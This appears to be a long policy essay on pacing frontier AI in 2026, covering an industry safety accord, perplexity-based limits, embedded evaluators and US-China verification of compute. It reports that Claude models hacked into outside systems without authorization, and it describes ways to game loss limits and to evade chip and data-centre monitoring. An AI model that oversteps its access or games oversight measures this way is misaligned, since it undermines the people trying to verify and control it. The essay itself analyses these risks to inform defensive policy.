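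On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
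2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

One clause of the agreement commits the signatories to preventing models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. When they signed, at least three of them had just been embarrassed by such incidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

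The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. It sets no limit on capabilities, so a company could comply fully and still develop AI as fast as it liked. The agreement is shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues, but it gives each company a reason to hire an outside auditor, and a deeper agreement could later use those auditors.

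### A yardstick, and a delay

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a measurement that companies normally keep secret. A language model first learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is −log *p*, and researchers average this over a test text. Perplexity expresses this average as a number of choices. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as if it were picking from ten equally likely words.

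Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's perplexity figures would help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The figures cover 13 models tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, which fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. This is better evidence for Amodei's first reason than his own statement, although it also comes from a company.

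Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. OpenAI's leaders took up the idea on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders want the laboratories to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up.

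The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

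Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and letting researchers use that model to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei described the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Its main merit is that an evaluator inside the company could check it against a calendar, unlike a promise to develop AI at a balanced rate.

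On December 4, within weeks of OpenAI publishing its loss curve, Kaplan published Anthropic's in response, with no treaty or inspectors involved. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised loss as a research tool but objected to limiting models by loss alone. Loss measures only pretraining, so it misses much of what makes models capable, and companies could game it. A limit on loss would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and learn from how well they do.

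OpenAI's models illustrate the first objection. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The 1972 missile agreement had the same weakness because it froze launchers but not warheads.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains that a company could game the limit by building a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but catching subtler ones would require someone to read the training code and data. Pachocki did not say who would do this.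 Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because a flawed standard would slow development somewhat and companies could improve it later.

Kaplan and Pachocki may also be bargaining. Any measure will restrict one company sooner than the other, so each has a reason to argue for terms that favor it, as the states do in Fearon's model.

### What each step depended on

| 2026 | Step | Did it depend on others? | Was there a new way to check? |
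|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Yes, competitors were pressing ahead | No |
| September | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI says it will follow | No | Yes, people with access rather than new technology |
| September | The United States and China take steps towards an incident hotline | Yes, both have to use it | No |
| September | Six companies sign the White House accord | They signed together, but promised to act whether or not a law followed | External auditors, reporting to each company's board |
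| November | OpenAI proposes shared limits on capability | Yes | A published yardstick, but no adjudicator |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining and adopts the 14-day wait | No | Only the evaluators it had already agreed to admit |

One reading is that alarm made developers and governments more willing to act, and that verification then became the stated condition for going further. The timing fits the first part of this reading well. Amodei's essay followed the Hugging Face attack by about two months, the other executives agreed within days, and the accord covered the same kind of accident. Nobody had invented a new way to inspect a rival in the meantime. Embedded evaluators need only desks, badges and laptops, and banking regulators have long used a similar arrangement.

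Alarm over the attack can't explain everything, because Anthropic was already asking for compulsory audits in June, before it happened. The attack seems to have changed how much Anthropic was prepared to do alone and how many rivals would say they agreed. Anthropic's greater willingness to act alone is still a large change from February, when it had declined to bind itself unless others did.

The second half of the reading is only partly right. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and he named verification as a challenge in dealing with authoritarian governments. But between American companies, he stressed a legal obstacle. OpenAI's condition for crossing a limit concerned how well developers understand and monitor their AI, so a company that could see everything its rivals did would still have to wait if it could not understand its own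 models.

Companies acting alone mostly took steps that did not affect their place in the race, while proposals to hold back the whole frontier depended on everyone taking part. The six-week delay is the main exception in the table, but a company that fears theft has its own reasons to protect its weights before it trains a more valuable model. A delay in training also does not stop the research that will make the next run better. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang, because a company can turn it into a sudden jump once it resumes training. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. That would be a better sign of restraint than the delay, because it slows the buildup of unused progress.

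### What the evaluators could tell the public

In September Anthropic proposed three measures of AI development inside a laboratory: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. It published its own figures for them in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Evaluators from several organizations were to check these figures, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams.

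METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was then given extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best available example of what outside checking can achieve. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers.

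The transparency-security trade-off appears here between companies in the same country, under the same laws. A rival that wants to know whether Anthropic is holding back has to rely on METR's judgment, much as with the neutral inspectorate that reports only its verdict. But METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, which is more than the Japanese observers on Soviet whaling ships offered.

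Access to the redacted evidence did not settle the question either, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain how to combine it. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would require measuring how much AI is speeding up a company's research. If people inside the company cannot agree on that, an inspector from a rival country will find it much harder to tell whether the company has exceeded the limit.

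### Reasons to doubt the companies

Dave Karpf, a long-time critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and was not worried enough to delay its share sale. It wanted the government to require everyone to do the testing Anthropic already did. OpenAI, by contrast, said it would delay going public in 2026 while its safety work continued. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay.

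Karpf objects to embedded evaluators on practical grounds. Bank supervisors work inside banks under a legal mandate backed by large fines, while evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have no such mandate or penalties behind them. Karpf expects evaluators who are paid a fifth of what the employees beside them earn to apply for jobs at the company. He argues that the money to match those salaries would have to come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

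The Soviet whaling inspectors answered to the ministry that set the catch targets, which gives Karpf's argument some support. METR disclosed the redactions, so it has not simply done what Anthropic would like, but Anthropic still decided what the public could read.

A rule that suits the leading company can still restrain the others, but the company's self-interest makes its support for the rule weaker evidence that it wants to cooperate. A company gives up nothing by asking its rivals to adopt practices it already follows. Delaying a training run or publishing a loss curve is better evidence, because either could help a competitor.

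Others doubt that Anthropic is restraining itself at all. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related point about the "race to the top", Amodei's term for setting an example that competitors copy. Anthropic's example is strongest when it leads, but leading also gives others a reason to race. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

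The companies may not be allowed to coordinate even if they want to. In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that makes Musk's models. They claimed that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. If the courts accepted the subscribers' argument, an agreement to show restraint would be illegal even if the companies could verify it perfectly.

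The US government could remove this obstacle but has shown little interest in binding rules. Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on September 14, two weeks before signing the accord. In November he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Better monitoring would not answer that objection, which is to regulation itself. A shift in the political balance may change the government's position sooner. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Lotz reports growing calls there for new restrictions.

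### Deadlock, or a dispute over who leads?

Amodei lists three kinds of agreement with China, from most to least feasible: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; a requirement to test before release; and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. This order follows the temptation to cheat more closely than the ease of checking, since a secret weapons project may be harder to find than a large data centre. A state could gain a great deal by secretly breaking a speed limit, but it gains little by letting its chatbots help terrorists, so a low probability of detection is enough to meet the compliance condition for that ban.

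Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore recommend that Washington threaten to throttle China's AI development and offer to drop the threat in exchange for a mutual slowdown.

China would still object even if inspection were perfect, so this would not be an assurance problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country values mutual restraint on equal terms at 6, and that each month of American lead a deal preserves adds half a point for the United States and subtracts half a point for China. China values an open race at 2, and the United States, which expects to win, values it at 11. China will then accept a frozen lead of up to 8 months, while the United States will insist on at least 10. No deal satisfies both, and better inspection would not change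 either limit.

An accident could make both countries more willing to reach a deal. If it lowered the value of racing by 2 points for each, China would accept a US lead of up to 12 months and the United States would settle for 6, so a deal could preserve any lead in that range. The threat of throttling would change only China's position. If it lowered China's value of racing from 2 to 0, China would again accept a US lead of up to 12 months, and a deal preserving a lead of 10 to 12 months would become possible. The threat might also convince Beijing that Washington wants to keep it behind for good, a reaction the model does not include.

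American companies have often made statements that would support such a suspicion. Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking coordination with China, and he rules out a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In an essay on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development". According to the passage StanislavKrym quoted, American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A pause that preserved that gap would be an agreement made for advantage, like the interwar naval ratio.

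Goldstein and Salib are American academics inferring what Beijing would accept, but China's official documents are consistent with their view. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government called for AI to remain under human control. It also opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development and using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organization for AI cooperation. China may be asking for equality because it wants a fair agreement, or because the demand is a respectable way to refuse one. Both statements also predate the alarms of 2026.

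The obstacles to cooperation between the two governments therefore seem to differ by issue. The hotline suggests that both prefer some cooperation to none on accidents, since neither has much to gain from a disaster on the other's side. There, and perhaps on biological weapons, each government mainly needs assurance that the other will cooperate, and better verification could help provide it. On the speed of development they seem closer to deadlock, though they may only disagree over terms. An offer to slow down on equal terms would help show which it is, but the United States is unlikely to make one if it means to keep both its lead and its export controls.

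## Should effort go into AI verification research or into building trust?

Anyone with money or time to spend on AI cooperation has to choose between building verification tools and changing what governments want or expect of one another. The right choice depends partly on how much inspectors can already check. If the United States and China mainly need assurance about accidents but disagree about who should lead the race, better verification will help with some promises much more than others.

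In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assessed which AI agreements two states that distrust each other could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They found that states could already verify a project that pools their resources. States cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years. A system for detecting AI emergencies might become verifiable in that time. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain very hard to verify. These judgments rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites and that armies and spy agencies will use the same chips for secret work.

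This seems to contradict the claim in AI Frontiers that inspectors could verify a slowdown today, but an inspector who may read everything needs little technology, while Harack and colleagues were looking for checks that a state would accept even in its most sensitive facilities. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly found that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but that physical inspections and other access can often replace the missing technology. Research therefore mainly produces checks that reveal less, which eases the transparency-security trade-off.

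### Counting the chips

Most verification plans start with chips because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an inventory by the research group Epoch AI, which counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but could match only 15 percent to specific buildings. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could probably find more.

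With a host's permission, inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras almost at once. A less intrusive method is for each chip to report its location. Servers in known places send the chip a signal and time its reply, which limits how far away it can be. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think current chips are not secure enough to prevent this.

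New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies are involved in making them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones, three firms make their high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. If every new chip went straight from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

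The search for hidden data centres is the weakest part of the plan. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model needs fewer chips and could be trained at a smaller site, which looks more like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to become unworkable sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring known sites.

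### Seeing what the chips compute

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a passive meter on a data centre's power supply, outside the chips, can detect hidden training when the operator claims to be running only finished models, provided the chips train in step with one another.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power, network traffic and chip activity. Accuracy falls when a developer splits the training among several computing providers. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detection based on power alone.

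That gap matters because forbidden jobs would be rare. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, ten of them forbidden, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of both forbidden and legal jobs. It would flag nine or ten forbidden jobs and about fifty legal ones, so roughly five alarms in six would be false. Inspectors would need a second method to tell the real alarms from the false ones. Scher and Thiergart also expect jobs to be difficult to classify by power use when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise them.

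They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when many groups train one model together. This would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

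Tamper-resistant records would allow more precise checks. A device on the network cables computes a fingerprint from the data passing between chips. This short code would change if anyone altered the data. The host keeps the data and the inspectors keep the fingerprints. Later, the host submits a sample of the data to a secure data centre that both sides oversee. Computers there check that the sample matches its fingerprint, rerun that part of the job, and compare the result with what the host declared.

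*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for the recording device, and Amodo is building a pilot of the re-running step. The idea also has support in China, where Dong's commentary from Tsinghua University, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, so that nobody has to take the developer's word. The shared data centre may be the hardest part to arrange, because each government would have to believe that the other could not spy on it there.

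Some checks can already run on private data without exposing it. Harack describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how organizations could inspect code together and then run it on data that none of them revealed to the others. The demonstration relied on a family of technologies that includes confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that keeps data hidden while the chip works on it. Harack considers this good enough for most commercial secrets but would not trust it against the United States or China if either tried hard to break it.

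People can also reveal violations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of checking: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology. If each layer independently had a 30 percent chance of catching a given violation, the three that rely on people would catch it 66 percent of the time, and all six would catch it 88 percent. Real layers would be less independent than this, because a government that intimidates whistleblowers will probably also coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

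### Years, money and fifty people

| Method | When it could be ready |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Almost immediately, if the host allows them in |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | After relatively little preparation |
| Confidential computing on existing chips | Now for commercial secrets, but not for state secrets |
| Monitoring devices outside the chips | Perhaps after several months of focused work, though important problems remain unsolved |
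| A tamper-proof processor attached to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version |
| New security features inside chips | Several years, because new chips must also replace a meaningful share of the old ones |

These estimates come from researchers in the field and assume an effort that has not happened. Scher and Thiergart made the two-year estimate in November 2024. In 2026, IFP wrote that most of the promising technologies were not yet working prototypes and that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide worked on technical AI verification.

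The equipment is expensive for a university but cheap for a government. According to IFP, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. IFP wants a consortium of companies and government agencies to provide shared hardware and run prize competitions.

Harack and colleagues favour devices outside the chips over new features inside them. AI chips are so complex that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished one without destroying it, so a government could never be sure that its rival's chip had no hidden functions. A network monitor can be much simpler, and two governments could make one together in an older factory because it does not need the most advanced manufacturing.

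Money may not solve some of the remaining problems. One is AI in weapons, which Vaynman and Volpe put in their dead zone. Another is measuring what a model can do. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Inspectors might prove that a government ran the agreed test on the right model and still not know whether the model was dangerous. Similarly, Baker and colleagues point out that showing a model stayed under a training compute limit does not show that the limit reduces the risk.

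### Gestures that mean something

The hotline between Washington and Beijing is the most visible recent attempt to build trust. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in September 2026. That made the proposal easier to discuss but avoided one of the main reasons for China's distrust.

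Other proposals build on regular contact. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adapting channels the two militaries already have. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries share their methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens. According to PYMNTS, the researchers MacCarthy and Schonander think regular communication is a more realistic way to improve safety than formal agreements.

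The psychologist Charles Osgood offered a more ambitious plan in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He thought one side could reverse a spiral of hostility by itself. That side should announce a modest concession, carry it out on schedule, invite the other side to respond in kind, and keep going for a while even if no response comes. Each step should be open to verification and small enough not to endanger national security. If the rival reciprocates, the next concessions can be larger.

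President John F. Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The two superpowers agreed on a hotline ten days later and signed the partial test ban in August. But the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened both governments, so it is hard to tell how much the gesture contributed. In 1985 the Soviet Union halted nuclear testing, which also looked like a step from Osgood's plan, but the Reagan administration declined to join the halt.

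The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a concession builds trust only if a government with bad intentions would be unwilling to make it. A gesture that gives up little doesn't build trust, because any government would make it. Kydd thinks Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War reassured the West because a government bent on expansion would have lost too much by making them.

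The assurance problem described earlier can show the difference. With those payoffs, a government holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose it is 60 percent sure, and its rival then makes a concession that every government with good intentions would make, but only a quarter of those with bad intentions would. The first government's confidence should rise to 86 percent, which is enough for it to hold back. If nine in ten governments with bad intentions would have made the same concession, its confidence rises only to 62.5 percent, and it still races.

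Anthropic's recent steps look modest by this standard. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, that the company's six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this model-based estimate is slightly too low. He estimates that the company's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research would have a larger effect if continued, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

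A rival learns nothing from a concession it can't see, however great the sacrifice. Embedded evaluators might confirm Anthropic's delay to the American public, but they would only persuade Beijing if it trusted them. Osgood's plan therefore needs some verification from the start, although checking one announced step is much easier than checking a whole industry.

### When checking offends

Verification can also damage trust. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). Their experiment paired a "principal" with an "agent" who had 120 points. The agent could give away any number of them, and the principal received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could leave the choice free or set a minimum. Agents said what they would give in each case.

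| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given without control | Average given with control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Imposing a low minimum cut the average gift by half or a quarter, because many agents who would have been generous gave little once the principal showed distrust. A high minimum raised the average gift because the extra money it forced from selfish agents exceeded what generous agents held back. Agents also gave more when the experimenters set the minimum than when the principal chose to impose it. When Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012, they found the same resentment, but it was usually too weak to make control counterproductive.

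The experiment studied students sharing points, not governments, and arms inspections are usually mutual, so neither side singles out the other. It is still a reason to avoid checks that are intrusive enough to offend but too weak to catch anyone. Its most useful finding for negotiators may be that people resent a rule less when it doesn't come from the person who benefits from it. A regime that both governments design should therefore provoke less resentment than one that Washington proposes and Beijing has to accept.

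### Four views on where the effort should go

IFP and Amodo want verification tools ready before governments need them. IFP mainly argues that without better technology, the only checks would be blunt ones, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. "Pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing. Precise tools would let governments restrict the most dangerous work and leave the rest alone. The Group of Scientific Experts, which prepared the test-ban monitoring system, is a good precedent for starting early.

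But the Group's work did not bring about the test-ban talks. Publishing the research is also risky, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that such work could guide evaders. IFP also combines its verification programme with stronger controls on chips and chip-making equipment, partly to increase American leverage. Beijing might reasonably see the whole package as a plan to keep China behind and monitor it to make sure it stays behind.

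Shlomit Wagman, who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes an AI agreement between the U.S. and China that does not depend on trust. Under the proposal in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), the two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in how much AI research AI does by itself, and each would slow or pause specified work when the signs appeared. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that both sides prefer to comply.

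Under this kind of agreement, neither side gives up anything until the danger is closer, and the climate experiments suggest that a known threshold can make cooperation easier. But it is hard to decide when the threshold has been reached. The evidence that left METR unsure about Anthropic would be just as ambiguous to two rival governments, which would also have a strong motive to interpret it differently. The agreement could therefore replace trust only if measurement were much better.

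Lifland of the AI Futures Project writes that the best course is to halt AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan starts with a unilateral pause but could still lead to an agreement that depends on verification. Lifland would accept, for example, the proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) for an international halt led by the United States and China, which makes verification central because the parties do not trust each other.

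A pause would be the kind of costly signal Kydd has in mind, and it may be less risky than it looks. In Gan's model, the follower initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader pauses, the follower loses that source of progress and needs longer to catch up than its initial lag suggests. But it still catches up. If China used the pause to do so and then declined to negotiate, the United States would have lost its lead and learned only that China prefers to race.

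The fourth view, defended by AI Frontiers, is that political will is the real constraint and that calls for more research can become an excuse for delay. Washington's withdrawal of its own Obninsk proposal supports this suspicion. Even the researchers most optimistic about verification say they depend on political will. Harack and colleagues write that without it, most AI computation will remain unverifiable.

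The best reply is that fifty researchers do little to delay a treaty. Governments can negotiate while engineers work, and good tools would remove the excuse that compliance can't be verified. A government that wants a deal should be able to say in advance which research result would satisfy it and what it would then sign, so asking for this can help show whether research is a pretext. A government that keeps raising the standard, as Reagan's officials did with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, probably does not want a deal.

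### A worked example

Invented numbers can show what this disagreement depends on. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that both governments become willing to make a deal, and a 10 percent chance that such a deal would work with today's verification tools. The chance of a working deal is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent.

If research raises the chance that verification tools work from 10 to 50 percent, the chance of success rises from 2 to 10 percent. If trust-building instead raises the chance of an opening for cooperation from 20 to 30 percent, the chance of success rises to only 3 percent. Doing both raises it to 15 percent. This 13-point gain is larger than the 9 points from adding their separate gains, because better tools also work in the additional openings that trust-building creates.

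Research wins here because it multiplies the chance of success by five, while trust-building multiplies it by one and a half. The sizes of the two multipliers decide the ranking, so fairly small changes to the inputs can reverse it:

| Assumptions | Research alone | Trust-building alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10% | 3% | 15% |
| Deals already work 50% of the time, and research raises this to 70% | 14% | 15% | 21% |
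| An opening has a 4% chance, and trust-building raises this to 24% | 2% | 2.4% | 12% |
| The new tools have a one-in-ten chance of being ready in time | 2.8% | 3% | 4.2% |

The second row is close to the view in AI Frontiers. If human inspectors could already verify a slowdown well, verification research would have much less to add. So this seemingly political argument is partly about how well a few dozen inspectors could catch a cheating government.

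The last row may be the most worrying. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, while Harack and colleagues wrote of five years of serious effort to make rules on data centres verifiable. If an opening for cooperation came in 2027, new security features inside chips would arrive too late. Research on inspection procedures, network monitors and power meters is more likely to be ready in time, even if the result is cruder.

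The example also leaves out cost. On the original numbers, trust-building would be better value than research only if it cost less than an eighth as much, which is possible because a few meetings between scientists cost far less than a cluster of AI chips. Once the tools exist, the same trust-building adds five points instead of one, so its value depends on what others have already done.

Finally, the calculation treats the two numbers as independent. Intrusive tools might frighten governments away. If they halved the chance of an opening, research would yield 5 percent instead of 10, which is still more than trust-building. An accident could both create an opening and make governments accept rougher checks. Some research might also raise both numbers, which would make it a better use of effort than either option in the example.

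### Research that rivals can do together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four kinds of joint work by the risk that they could speed up AI in general, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or give somebody a chance to do harm. It argues that rivals could more easily cooperate on verification methods and shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, than on sharing infrastructure or running evaluations together. A method for proving how much compute a training run used, for example, would do little to make AI more capable.

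Joint work also makes the tools easier to trust. A government is more likely to accept a network monitor that its own engineers helped design. Similarly, American and Soviet scientists in the Joint Verification Experiment came to understand each other's instruments by using them on real explosions. The main danger is that one side's engineers might hide a weakness in the tools that would later let their government cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

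Efforts to build trust can start from an existing research community. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most of the American work has no foreign co-author. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by a group that included Chinese and Western researchers, discusses verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It finds that the mechanisms vary in maturity and calls for further research and testing that both countries can trust. The paper does not commit either government to anything, but it means that some of the people who would advise them have begun to agree on what needs testing.

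IFP's proposed "grand challenge" could become a more practical version. Each team would get a small cluster, sign mock agreements with other teams, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP suggests national AI institutes and companies as entrants. If Chinese and American teams both took part, they would learn which verification tools fail, and each would see how hard the other tried to make them work.

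Tests for dangerous abilities are another candidate. Some would have to stay secret because they contain information about weapons, but GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* points out that scientists could standardize others for open international use. Chinese and American scientists could run the same open test on their own models and compare results without access to each other's data centres. They would also be working on the measurements that Wagman's warning signs depend on, and they might learn whether their governments share the same worries.
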